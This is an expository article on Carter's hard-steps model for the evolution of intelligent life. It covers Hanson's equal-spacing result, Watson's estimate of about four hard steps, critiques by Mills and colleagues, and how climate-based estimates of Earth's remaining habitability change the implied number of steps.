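# Refinements of the hard-steps model by Hanson, Watson, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues

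## Carter's argument that intelligent life needed improbable steps

The hard-steps model is a mathematical account of why intelligent life appeared so late in Earth's history. According to the model, evolution had to complete a few steps so improbable that on most planets it never completes them before the star makes the planet uninhabitable. If that is right, civilisations are very rare even if planets like Earth are common. Brandon Carter, an astrophysicist at the Paris Observatory, set out the argument in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). His version was fairly rough, and later studies refined it. The economist Robin Hanson worked on the timing of the steps in 1998, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson worked on their number in 2008, and Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues worked on how improbable each step was in *The Timing of Evolutionary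 Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). All three studies start from the same coincidence between two numbers that Carter used.

### Two timescales that had no reason to match

Carter estimated that evolution on Earth had taken about 4 billion years (Gyr), give or take a few tens of percent. He put the Sun's main-sequence lifetime, the period in which it burns hydrogen steadily, at about 10 Gyr and assumed Earth could stay habitable for that long. So humans appeared roughly halfway through that time.

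Carter thought the near match between the two times remarkable because they have different causes. Evolution is slow because living things are so complicated, while the Sun lasts long because gravity is so weak. The two processes, he wrote, "have nothing directly to do with each other". The independence assumption is that the time evolution needs to produce intelligence is unrelated to the lifetime of the star. Two unrelated timescales could differ by a factor of a thousand or a billion in either direction, so it would be an unlikely coincidence if they were nearly equal.

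Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, tested the principle on physical quantities that are known to be unrelated. Of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38, or 1.3 percent, have a half-life within a factor of ten of one Earth year. Six percent have one within a factor of ten of the 1.3-second rotation period of the first pulsar discovered, and 0.5 percent within a factor of ten of the Sun's 230-million-year orbit around the galaxy. This is a useful check, but the choice of half-lives favors the principle because they range over dozens of orders of magnitude. If the time evolution needs could only lie between 0.1 and 1,000 Gyr, with each power of ten equally likely, it would fall within a factor of ten of the Sun's lifetime half the time. The independence assumption therefore has force only for someone who has no idea, to within many orders of magnitude, how long intelligence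 takes to evolve, which Carter held was true of everyone.

### Three possibilities for the expected time

The dispute is over the average time evolution would take to produce intelligence on a planet like Earth if its star never burned out. Nobody can calculate this time from biology. It could be much shorter than the star's actual lifetime, about equal to it, or much longer.

If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than the Sun's lifetime, it should have appeared while the Sun was young. If it depended on one random event with an average wait of 0.5 Gyr, the chance of still waiting after 5 Gyr would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Carter rejected this possibility because he could think of no particular reason why our arrival should have been delayed for so long. However, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady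 and colleagues (2024) propose that Earth's surface was for a long time unfit for humans and for some of the steps that led to them, which would explain the delay by geology rather than luck.

An expected time about equal to the star's lifetime would fit the dates. Carter set this possibility aside because he assumed the two timescales were independent, which would make a close match an unlikely coincidence. He would reconsider it only if evidence emerged against both alternatives.

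The remaining possibility is that the expected time is much longer than the star's lifetime. Carter argued that humans' existence is weak evidence against this, even if evolution needs 1,000 Gyr on average, because of an observation selection effect. This is a bias in evidence that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers arose. He gave the example of a farmer who wants to know whether mice or rats are taking wheat from his barn. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse, but this is weak evidence against rats because he used a mousetrap, which could hardly have caught a rat.

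Humans looking at their own history are in much the same position as the farmer. If intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than stars last, most planets never produce intelligent life. On the few lucky ones, intelligence has to appear before the star dies, but it is unlikely to appear very early, since that would take even more luck. Any beings who work out the age of their sun will therefore usually find, as humans have, that a good part of its life has gone.

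By itself, the date when observers appeared on Earth is evidence against short average waits, but it barely distinguishes a wait of 10 Gyr from one of 1,000 Gyr. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a rule under which a theory gains support from the share of observers who would have evidence like ours, not from the number of observers it predicts. Suppose that observers require a single random event within a 10 Gyr window. Among planets where the event happens in time, the share that get their observers between 4 and 6 Gyr, as Earth did, is 0.03 percent for an average wait of 0.5 Gyr, 1.6 percent for 1 Gyr, 19 percent for 10 Gyr and 20 percent for 1,000 Gyr. Only the independence assumption separates the last two cases, so someone who doubts it can accept the rest of the argument and still believe that intelligence takes about as long as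 a star lasts.

Carter also used the selection effect to make a separate, simpler point. He argued that the existence of life on Earth does not show that life is common, because we were bound to find life on our own planet however rare it is elsewhere. Whitmire disagrees. He assesses the evidence from a standpoint before life began and, starting from even odds that life starts easily, finds a probability above 0.91 that it does. This seems to treat Earth as a planet that we could have found lifeless, but nobody picked Earth in advance and then waited to see whether life would appear. The dispute does not affect Carter's argument about intelligence, which relies on when intelligence arrived and not on the fact that it did.

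### Hard steps and easy steps

Carter estimated that strong selection aimed steadily at our present state could have produced it tens of thousands of times faster than evolution did. But selection favours whatever helps in current conditions, and those conditions change in no consistent direction. He therefore modelled the evolution of intelligence as a set of required steps, each with a fixed chance of happening per unit of time. The expected waiting time of a step, the average time it would take if there were no deadline, is one divided by that rate.

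The model compares the expected waiting time for each required step with the habitable window T, the time between when a planet can first support life and when it can no longer support complex life. A step is easy if its expected waiting time is short compared with T. Easy steps happen almost everywhere, so the model can leave them out. Carter's example was the eye, because even a crude light detector is useful nearly anywhere. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is much longer than T. Carter called these steps "critical" in 1983, and Hanson and Watson also use that term. Wings look more difficult than eyes, but they don't count because intelligence does not require them.

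Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrated the distinction between easy and hard steps with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy for a player with hundreds of throws but hard for one with only a dozen, who succeeds about one time in four. The model's hard steps are usually far less likely to succeed in the time available.

The simplest case has a single hard step. Let its expected waiting time be 1,000 Gyr and let the window be 5 Gyr. The chance that the step happens in time is

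1 − e^(−5/1,000) ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5 percent, which is practically the window divided by the waiting time. Now take a million such planets. About 5,000 of them succeed. Roughly 1,000 do so in the first Gyr and 996 in the fifth, the slight drop being due to the planets that have already succeeded and left the pool. So when the step does happen, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, and the average date is 2.5 Gyr. Make the step ten times harder, with a wait of 10,000 Gyr, and only about 500 planets succeed. Their dates have the same spread and the same average. An observer on one of them could not tell from the date how lucky the planet had been.

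When several hard steps are needed, their probabilities multiply. Two steps like the one above, if they can happen in either order, would both happen on about one planet in 40,000. Carter noted that even one step could leave us alone in the galaxy if its waiting time were more than ten billion times the window.

### The dates on Earth

Testing the model takes dates, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected these:

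| Event | Date | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Oceans | 4.4 to 4.2 Gyr ago | Earliest time at which life could have begun |
| First evidence of life | 4.1 to 3.5 Gyr ago | Abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, had happened |
| Complex cells | 1.9 to 1.6 Gyr ago | Earliest evidence of eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus and mitochondria |
| Sexual reproduction | By 1.2 Gyr ago | Organisms combine genes from two parents |
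| Humans | Now | *Homo sapiens* appears about 200,000 years ago, the earliest art about 80,000 |
| End of complex life | 0.8 to 1.3 Gyr from now | The brightening Sun makes Earth too hot |

Eukaryotes include animals, plants and fungi, but not bacteria. Their cells hold DNA in a nucleus and get energy from mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Biologists call the origin of eukaryotic cells eukaryogenesis. The table gives a window of 5.0 to 5.7 Gyr from the formation of the oceans to the end of complex life, and about four fifths of it has passed.

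Some of these dates are uncertain. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, notes that the carbon in a 4.1 Gyr-old crystal, the oldest candidate for a trace of life, could also have a non-biological source. She considers the signs from 3.8 to 3.7 Gyr ago tenuous and finds abundant evidence only from about 3.5 Gyr ago. Genetic estimates, however, date the last common ancestor of everything now alive to around 4.2 Gyr ago. Life may have begun almost as soon as there were oceans, or most of a Gyr later.

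The origin of complex cells may also be hard to fit into a model that treats each step as one event at one moment. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, used the ages of duplicated genes to estimate when the parts of the cell came together. They estimate that the process began about 3.0 Gyr ago, that mitochondria were being acquired by about 2.2 Gyr ago, and that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes dates from 1.80 to 1.67 Gyr ago. If they are right, eukaryogenesis lasted about a billion years. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the arrival of mitochondria would have sped up mutation in the host cell, making changes in its genes look older than they are.

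The date for the origin of sex comes from a fossil red alga. *Precise age of Bangiomorpha pubescens dates the origin of eukaryotic photosynthesis* reports new measurements of the surrounding rocks that put the fossil's age at about 1.05 Gyr, rather than 1.2. This revision changes only the latest possible date for the origin of sex, which may be as old as complex cells.

### Why Carter allowed only one or two hard steps

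In 1983 Carter assumed a much longer future, with Earth staying habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen steadily, or about another 5 Gyr. This assumption limits the number of hard steps. The chance that any one hard step has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t, so the chance that n of them have happened is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete all n steps within the habitable window, a fraction of about (1/2)^n do so in the first half. That fraction is one in two for one step, one in four for two, one in eight for three, and about one in a thousand for ten. Humans arrived about halfway through the window. Carter judged this quite consistent with one or two steps, and found three or more increasingly difficult to believe. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and the final breakthrough in brain development.

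The result surprised Carter. He had assumed that the hard steps were very numerous, because the fossil record seemed to show steady progress towards humans, with some important novelty such as the placenta every hundred million years or so. He considered two explanations. The one he preferred was that most of the novelties were unnecessary, and a civilisation of egg-laying animals would have done just as well. The other was that a change in climate would end Earth's habitability long before the Sun ran out of fuel, which would leave room for more steps. The climate explanation now looks stronger. Estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable have since fallen to about 1 Gyr, and by 2007 Carter himself favoured five or six steps.

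Carter's 1983 argument concerned only the date of the last step and left open the spacing of the earlier ones. Once the window had shrunk, the number of steps needed a proper estimate. Carter also had no way to say how difficult any step was, and it is not obvious that anyone could, because steps with waits of 1,000 Gyr and 10,000 Gyr result in the same dates.

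## Hanson's result that hard steps take similar times

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) asked how a step that takes many trillions of years on an average planet could have happened on Earth within a few hundred million years of the step before it. He gave the mathematical answer in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). On the rare planets that complete every step before the deadline, the hard steps all take about the same time, even if some are much harder than others.

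### Why difficulty drops out

Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and each has a constant chance per unit of time once the step before it is complete. Write τ₁, τ₂, …, τₙ for their expected waiting times. The probability density for step i to take a time tᵢ, meaning the probability per Gyr of a wait of about that length, is

(1/τᵢ) e^(−tᵢ/τᵢ).

Multiplying these together gives the density for a whole history:

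[1/(τ₁τ₂…τₙ)] × e^(−t₁/τ₁ − t₂/τ₂ − … − tₙ/τₙ).

On a planet that succeeds, the times add up to less than the habitable window T. Since every τ is far longer than T, the exponent is close to zero and the exponential factor is close to 1. With a window of 5 Gyr and two steps that each have an expected wait of 1,000 Gyr, the factor lies between 0.995 and 1. This leaves 1/(τ₁τ₂…τₙ), which doesn't depend on the dates, so every set of dates that puts the steps in the right order and inside the window is about equally likely.

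Difficulty still determines how many planets succeed. Adding up the density over all the permitted dates gives a success chance of

Tⁿ / (n! × τ₁τ₂…τₙ),

where n! is the number of orders in which n events can fall. Two steps with waits of 1,000 Gyr would both happen within 5 Gyr on one planet in 40,000 if the order did not matter. If the second has to wait for the first, the figure is one in 80,000.

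Placing n points at random on a line of length T, and numbering them from left to right, also makes every ordered set of dates equally likely. The points cut the line into n + 1 intervals, which are the n waits plus the time left after the last step. These intervals all have the same average length, T/(n + 1), as can be shown by placing n + 1 points at random on a circle of circumference T instead. The n + 1 gaps on the circle add up to T and none is special, so each averages T/(n + 1). Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it turns that point into the two ends of the window and leaves the other n points as the steps.

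Carter calls this the equal spacing property. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (Lingam and Loeb, 2018) uses the same T/(n + 1) rule and a formula for the chance that step k of n has happened by a given time. This is the chance that at least k of n random points in the window fall before that time. If complex cells were the third of five hard steps and arose 2.5 Gyr into a 5.2 Gyr window, the chance of their arising by then was 46 percent, so their date is close to the middle of the range the model predicts.

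Even large differences in difficulty barely change how long the steps take on successful planets, where all of them finish within the available window. Suppose the window is 5 Gyr and there are two steps, the first with an expected wait of 100 Gyr and the second with one of 10,000 Gyr. On successful planets, each takes about 1.67 Gyr on average, and the first is quicker by only about 20 million years. The second step would usually take thousands of Gyr, but no observers arise on planets where it takes that long.

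### Five locks in one hour

Hanson imagines a person who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, and each later lock has one more dial, so each lock takes ten times as long as the one before. All five open within the hour only about once in 10,000 attempts. In those successful attempts, the average times are as follows:

| Lock | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time in a successful hour (hours) |
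|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take roughly their usual times. The four-dial and five-dial locks both take about 14 minutes, although one is ten times harder than the other, and about 14 minutes remain after the last lock opens. The three-dial lock's expected time is the whole hour, so it is neither clearly easy nor clearly hard, but its average time here is already close to that of the hard locks.

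### Whether early life must be easy

Hanson's result makes life's early appearance on Earth weaker evidence that life starts easily. If life was one of several hard steps, the first interval would usually be short compared with the window anyway, because the other steps also had to fit in. In *The Precambrian Evolution of Terrestrial Life* (1985), the palaeontologist Andrew Knoll had written that the early date suggests a reasonably high chance of life arising under the right conditions.

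The first step takes longer than a time x only if all n random points miss the first x of the window. The chance that it takes x or less is therefore 1 − (1 − x/T)ⁿ. For four hard steps in a window of 5.2 Gyr, the chance that the first takes 0.4 Gyr or less is

1 − (1 − 0.4/5.2)⁴ ≈ 0.27.

So even if an easy start to life was certain to have happened by then, the early date favors it by less than four to one. Someone who began at even odds should end up just under 80 percent confident that life starts easily, a fairly modest shift.

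The result depends heavily on how early life began. If life took 0.7 Gyr to start, which would fit the abundant evidence from 3.5 Gyr ago, the chance rises to 44 percent and the date is almost no help. If it took only 0.1 Gyr in a window of 5.8 Gyr, the chance falls to about 7 percent, and the odds in favor of easy life could reach fifteen to one. That would be substantial evidence, but nobody has dates good enough to establish such a quick start, so for now early life is weak evidence that life starts easily. Even well-known fossils are disputed. *No Early Earth Life?* recounts how Schopf announced 11 types of microfossil from 3.5 Gyr-old rocks in 1993, and how Martin Brasier challenged the claim in 2002.

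### Timing tests on the fossil record

Hanson proposed using the result to test lists of candidate steps. The intervals between true hard steps, and the time left after the last one, should follow a single, roughly exponential distribution. Several hard steps should not fall within a short period, so he concluded that our ancestors passed through at most one in the last 100 million years.

At first sight the record of life on Earth fits this result, since Hanson counted about five periods of comparable length. Life left traces within 0.5 to 0.9 Gyr of Earth's cooling, and large complex cells followed about 2 Gyr later. Evolution sped up after another 0.8 Gyr, perhaps because of sex, and widespread multicellular life came 0.5 Gyr after that. The last period is the 0.6 Gyr from then to the present.

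Hanson then noted that complex cells needed oxygen, so their first fossils might mark a change in the atmosphere rather than a hard step, which could have happened earlier in populations too small to leave fossils. Brains have grown in both birds and mammals since the dinosaurs died out, so if large brains needed a hard step, it probably happened before the two lineages split, at least 0.3 Gyr ago. After these adjustments, he estimated seven to nine hard steps, typically about 0.3 Gyr apart.

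That version predicts that Earth will stay habitable for only about another 0.3 Gyr. Current estimates are that it will remain habitable for complex life for another 0.8 to 1.3 Gyr. If the time left averaged 0.3 Gyr, it would have only about a 7 percent chance of reaching 0.8 Gyr, so Hanson's steps were probably too close together.

These tests are generally hard to fail, though. Under the model, the standard deviation of each interval for n hard steps is √(n/(n + 2)) times its mean, or 82 percent of the mean for four steps, so very uneven histories are normal. With five hard steps in 5.5 Gyr, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least one interval will last 2 Gyr or more, so the long wait for complex cells is consistent with the model. According to a letter in the journal *Inference*, researchers have found Earth's history roughly consistent with between two and ten steps.

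### Branching histories and changing odds

In *The great filter, branching histories and unlikely events*, Aldous (2012) argues mathematically that a common objection to the model "has no force". The objection is that the model assumes a single path to intelligence, when evolution could have taken countless others. Aldous replaces the single path with a tree in which many changes are possible at each fork, and the first to happen decides the direction.

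For example, suppose three different changes could come next, with expected waits of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 Gyr. The expected wait for the first of them is about 590 Gyr, still far longer than the window. So the fork takes as long as a single hard step would, whichever change comes first.

Aldous also allowed the chance of success to grow with time. Hanson explains in *New Hard Steps Results* that hard steps still take similar times if the chance of success per unit of time starts near zero and rises in proportion to the time spent waiting. The time left at the end, however, is then only half as long, on average, as the wait for each step. Four such steps in 5.4 Gyr would average 1.2 Gyr each and leave 0.6 Gyr. The time left therefore matches the average step only if the chance per unit of time is constant.

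Dead ends are a more serious complication because they can make a hard step look quick. If a step has an expected wait of 1,000 Gyr, and life on the planet typically falls into an irreversible dead end after 0.1 Gyr, the step happens first only once in 10,000 cases, and when it does, it takes about 0.1 Gyr. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, add dead ends and catastrophes that undo earlier steps, and find that hard steps can then come quickly or in clusters. A short interval is therefore not enough to rule out a candidate hard step.

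### An evenly spaced history without hard steps

In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues accept that the usual candidates for hard steps are evenly spaced but suggest that none of them was hard. The candidates they examine are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are 0.84 Gyr apart on average, with the shortest gaps at 0.5 to 0.6 Gyr and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 Gyr. Mills and colleagues grant that this pattern makes the hard-steps model more plausible, and they do not claim to have refuted it.

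They first dispute the idea that an event must be improbable if it happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, probably nobody would recognise them as a second origin. This loss should be especially likely for old events, and four of the five candidate hard steps are more than half a billion years old.

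An event can also be unique, even if it was not difficult, because the first lineage to succeed stopped the others. The first oxygen-producing microbes may have outcompeted their rivals before those rivals had fully evolved the same chemistry. By filling the air with oxygen, they also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, which made a second origin of life much less likely.

Mills and colleagues explain the dates mainly by oxygen. Complex cells needed between 0.001 and 0.4 percent of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has held since about 2.2 Gyr ago and perhaps longer. Animals probably needed 0.1 to 1 percent, though this is disputed. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, humans need 53 to 59 percent, and oxygen has reliably exceeded that only for the last 0.4 Gyr. By this account, humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history,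 so their late arrival is not surprising.

This is good evidence that Carter was wrong to treat Earth as equally suitable throughout its history, but it only sets the earliest dates at which humans and animals could have appeared. Air that humans could breathe existed for 0.4 Gyr before humans appeared, and by some estimates there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before the first animals.

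Photosynthesis is a bigger gap in the account, because it produced the oxygen and so could not have depended on oxygen rising first. Mills and colleagues suggest that it may not have been possible until the oceans cooled below about 70°C, but in many climate models the early oceans were already between 0 and 40°C. If photosynthesis was itself a hard step, the later delays all depended on an unlikely event. Mills and colleagues also acknowledge that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, it would be a geological hard step.

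Mills and colleagues also object to how Hanson, Watson and others chose their candidate hard steps. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a list of major evolutionary transitions, which are reorganisations of life such as the origin of complex cells. Biologists have since narrowed the term to events in which formerly independent organisms combine into a new kind of individual. That definition includes the colonies of the Portuguese man o' war, which humans did not need, but excludes photosynthesis, which humans could not exist without. Mills and colleagues therefore call it a "category error" to use such a list as a list of hard steps. The objection seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who counts hard steps by counting transitions, but it does not affect Hanson's derivation.

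### Whether the even spacing is a coincidence

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson concedes that any one of the known steps might have been waiting for the environment to change, or for some slow process to finish. But without hard steps, he sees no reason why the candidates should be roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them should be about as long as the time Earth has left. He calls the latter a "remarkable coincidence". He adds that if there was even one hard step, Carter's model still applies to the part of the window that remains after subtracting the delays.

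Hanson is right that Mills and colleagues have no general explanation for the spacing, but the spacing is weaker evidence than he suggests, partly because it is more even than his own model predicts. If five points are scattered at random over 5.5 Gyr, all four gaps between them are at least 0.5 Gyr only about 10 percent of the time. The evenness may partly result from how researchers picked the candidates. Lingam and Loeb, who proposed the same five, first settled on five as the most plausible number and then used the fossil record to identify them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list sex in place of photosynthesis and animals, which leaves a gap of around 2 Gyr between life and complex cells and a much shorter one between complex cells and sex.

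The match with the time left is somewhat better evidence, but it isn't remarkable either. With five hard steps in 5.5 Gyr, the time left has about a 51 percent chance of falling within a factor of two of 0.84 Gyr. If there were no hard steps and the time left was equally likely to be anything up to 5 Gyr, the chance would be 25 percent. On those assumptions, the match favors hard steps by about two to one.

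Hanson's other objection is that the universe appears empty, so civilisations that spread visibly through space must be extremely rare. He argues that without hard steps, something else has to explain this rarity. It could be a one-off condition that almost no planet meets, such as having the right composition from the start. If planets like Earth usually do produce civilisations, the obstacle must lie ahead of us. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but the rarity is a reason to look for improbability somewhere, not specifically in a series of evolutionary steps.

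Observations of other planets could distinguish between the two accounts better than the dates of events in Earth's history can. Mills and colleagues expect signs of life to be rare on Earth-like planets if the origin of life was hard. If only photosynthesis was hard, many such planets should have atmospheres like the early Earth's, and very few should have oxygen. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets.

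## Watson's estimate of how many hard steps there were

If each hard step and the time left after the last one have the same average length, the number of steps follows from how long evolution took to produce humans and how long Earth will stay habitable. Watson's best guess, in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008), was four. He also derived a probability distribution for the date of each step, which let him compare a sequence of candidate steps with the fossil record.

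### The date of each step

Take a window of length T with n hard steps, and ask how likely step k is to happen at a time t after the window opens. The k − 1 earlier steps must all fall before t, which contributes a factor of t^(k−1). The n − k later steps must fall between t and the end of the window, which contributes (T − t)^(n−k). Scaling the product so that the total probability is 1 gives a density of

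n! / [(k − 1)! (n − k)!] × t^(k−1) × (T − t)^(n−k) / Tⁿ.

As in Hanson's derivation, the difficulty of the steps cancels out. Step k happens on average at time kT/(n + 1), so four steps in a 5 Gyr window happen on average after 1, 2, 3 and 4 Gyr. The standard deviation is 0.8 Gyr for the first and last steps and 1 Gyr for the middle two, so a step that came a billion years early or late would still be consistent with the model.

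### Four steps from two numbers

Watson took the window to run from 4 Gyr ago, around the end of the heavy asteroid bombardment of the young Earth, to 1 Gyr from now. Humans therefore appeared 4 Gyr into a 5 Gyr window. In a window of length T, the last of n steps falls on average at nT/(n + 1), and setting 5n/(n + 1) equal to 4 gives n = 4. By the same calculation, the best estimate of n for any window is the time elapsed divided by the time left.

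Carter's argument against large numbers of steps also applies here, using the first four fifths of the window instead of the first half. The chance that at least 1 Gyr of the 5 Gyr window remains after n hard steps is 0.8ⁿ, which is 41 percent for four steps, 11 percent for ten, and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. On a planet that needed a hundred hard steps, observers would typically appear only about 50 million years before the window closed.

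Watson concluded that n, the number of hard steps, was below ten, but the date of our arrival cannot narrow it much further. An arrival at about 4 Gyr is equally likely with four steps or five. With two or eight steps, it is about 80 percent as likely as with four, and with a single step it is half as likely. The calculation does give strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps.

It also gives no evidence against a long series of easy steps. A hundred steps that each took 40 million years on average would produce intelligence after 4 ± 0.4 Gyr without any luck. Like Hanson, Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008) objects to this alternative because the universe appears empty.

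### Matching the steps to events

Watson began with seven of the eight major evolutionary transitions on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, leaving out the change from solitary animals to colonies. McCabe and Lucas (2010), in *On the origin and evolution of life in the Galaxy*, repeated his comparison with slightly different dates. For each transition, they calculated the chance that it would have happened by its actual date. A figure near 50 percent means the transition came near the middle of its predicted range.

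The table gives their results for seven steps and for five. The last column applies the same calculation to a list of four.

| Transition | Gyr after the window opened | Seven steps | Five steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules enclosed in compartments | 0.2 | 25% | | |
| Genes linked into chromosomes | 0.4 | 10% | | |
| DNA and proteins, and with them bacteria | 0.5 | 3% | 41% | 34% |
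| Complex cells | 2.1 | 33% | 70% | 56% |
| Sex | 2.5 | 23% | 50% | |
| Animals, plants and fungi | 2.8 | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Human language | 4.0 | 21% | 33% | 41% |

The seven steps Watson started with fit poorly because life began too quickly. If the first three transitions were all hard, they had only a 3 percent chance of being completed within 0.5 Gyr. Watson found that the fit improved considerably if he merged them into a single step, the origin of bacteria, which left five. *Is there anybody out there?* (2008), the University of East Anglia's announcement of his study, also omits sex and lists four steps: bacteria, complex cells, specialised cells that allow complex bodies, and intelligent life with language. Popular accounts of Watson's work therefore disagree on the number. Nautilus' *What Earth Tells Us About Life, Intelligence & the Universe* (2013), for example, credits him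 with the original seven.

McCabe and Lucas scored each list by the average distance of its percentages from 50 and concluded that five steps fit best. Their five-step list scores about 14 points, but the four-step list scores about 10, which is a better fit. They missed it because they built their lists by working backwards from humans, so they never tried leaving out sex while keeping the origin of bacteria.

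This comparison is not a good basis for choosing between four and five hard steps. If the model were exactly right, its percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and would lie 25 points from 50 on average. Both lists give percentages closer to 50 than a true list normally would, probably because people chose the candidate steps already knowing their dates. The comparison does show that the chemistry leading to the first bacteria is unlikely to have included three separate hard steps, at least if it all took place on Earth.

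Watson's other approach was to look for major reorganisations of Earth's biogeochemical cycles, which move elements such as carbon and oxygen between living things, air, water and rock. He suggested that two boundaries between geological eons might mark hard steps. One, between the Archean and the Proterozoic, was about 2.5 Gyr ago. The other, between the Proterozoic and the Phanerozoic, when large animals spread, was about 0.54 Gyr ago. These fall 1.5 and 3.5 Gyr into his window, within about half a Gyr of the average dates for the second and third of four steps, respectively.

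One advantage of this approach is that it does not rely on a list that biologists drew up for another purpose. But a reorganisation of the planet's chemistry could follow a hard step after a long delay, or have a purely geological cause, so the boundaries are only a rough guide to when the steps happened.

### The upper limit on intelligence

According to the university's announcement, Watson put the probability of each step at 10 percent or less. With four steps, the chance of intelligence evolving over 4 Gyr is then less than 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent. The limit is lower still if the steps have to happen in order. If each step's expected waiting time were ten times the 4 Gyr window, all four would happen in time and in the right order on only about one planet in 240,000.

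The 10 percent seems to come mainly from the definition of a hard step, since the dates of the steps don't depend on their difficulty and so can't be used to estimate it. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, objected in Space.com's *Intelligence* that nobody can estimate the probability of intelligent life from a single instance without fully understanding how it evolved. This is a fair objection to the limit of 0.01 percent, but a weaker one to the estimate of n, which relies on when the steps happened, not on how often they happen elsewhere.

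### Why other counts differ

When Carter returned to the subject in 2007, he used a longer window than Watson, nearly 6 Gyr, of which about five sixths had passed. He judged that anything from four to eight steps would fit. His preferred six were the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and humans.

Carter's count of six hard steps depends on life having started on Mars. Life appeared on Earth so soon after conditions became suitable that its origin looks too quick to be one of six hard steps. But Mars may have become habitable earlier, and meteorites could have carried life from there to Earth. If evolution took place only on Earth, Carter preferred to count the origin of life as easy, which left five hard steps. McCabe and Lucas went further and suggested that life might have begun elsewhere in the galaxy, because to fit all seven of Watson's transitions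 they had to assume a start around 6 Gyr ago, before Earth existed.

Carter also argued for six hard steps from the four geological eons. The Archean and the Proterozoic each lasted about twice as long as the other two, so he assigned two steps to each of them and one to each of the others. This argument adds little, because the model allows the intervals between steps to differ by a factor of two or much more.

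The estimated number of hard steps can also fall if the window opened later. Carter considered whether it opened only when the air contained enough oxygen for large animals, less than 1 Gyr ago. If it then stayed open for another 1 Gyr from now, the estimate would return to one or two steps. He rejected the idea because he thought living things had produced the oxygen, which made its rise part of the evolution he was trying to explain.

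Hanson, who counted seven to nine steps in 1998, has also lowered his estimate. In *Fewer Harder Steps*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he estimates that Earth's history so far has had time for only one or two, and even less time for hard steps if slow processes, such as the build-up of oxygen or the gradual growth of animal brains, took up part of that history.

### A longer future means fewer steps

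The other half of the estimate is the time left, which depends on climate models. As the Sun brightens, Earth warms, and rain dissolves silicate rock faster. The reaction takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and the carbon ends up in rock on the sea floor. This offsets part of the warming but also deprives plants of the carbon dioxide they need. In most models so far, plants starve about 1 Gyr from now, before the heat could kill them.

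Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, trace estimates of how long plants will survive back to a 1982 study in which James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants had only another 0.1 Gyr left. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised this to 0.9 Gyr in 1992, because plants such as maize can live on much less carbon dioxide than Lovelock and Whitfield had assumed.

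Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, then argued that warming speeds up weathering less than earlier models assumed. Those models typically assumed that 10 to 20°C of warming would make rock weather 2.7 times as fast, but recent data suggest that it takes 30 to 40°C. With this weaker response, carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even rises again for a time, so plants survive until the heat kills them. That happens after about 1.6 billion years if they can stand an average temperature of 50°C, and after 1.86 billion years if they can stand 65°C.

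Dividing Watson's 4 Gyr by each of these figures shows how far the count depends on them:

| Source of the estimate | Time left (Gyr) | Hard steps implied |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield | 0.1 | 40 |
| Caldeira and Kasting | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Watson | 1 | 4 |
| Graham and colleagues | 1.6 to 1.86 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf | 1.35 to 1.87 | 2.1 to 3.0 |

Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model and found that simpler models had exaggerated the warming. Their shortest estimate of how long plants will survive assumes that weathering responds strongly to temperature and that plants need 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If some plants can survive on 1 part per million, the estimate rises to 1.84 Gyr, even with the same weathering response. Zhu and Graham (2026), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future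 Lifespan*, added seafloor weathering and random changes in volcanic activity. Both can shorten the time plants have left, but it is still likely to exceed 1 Gyr.

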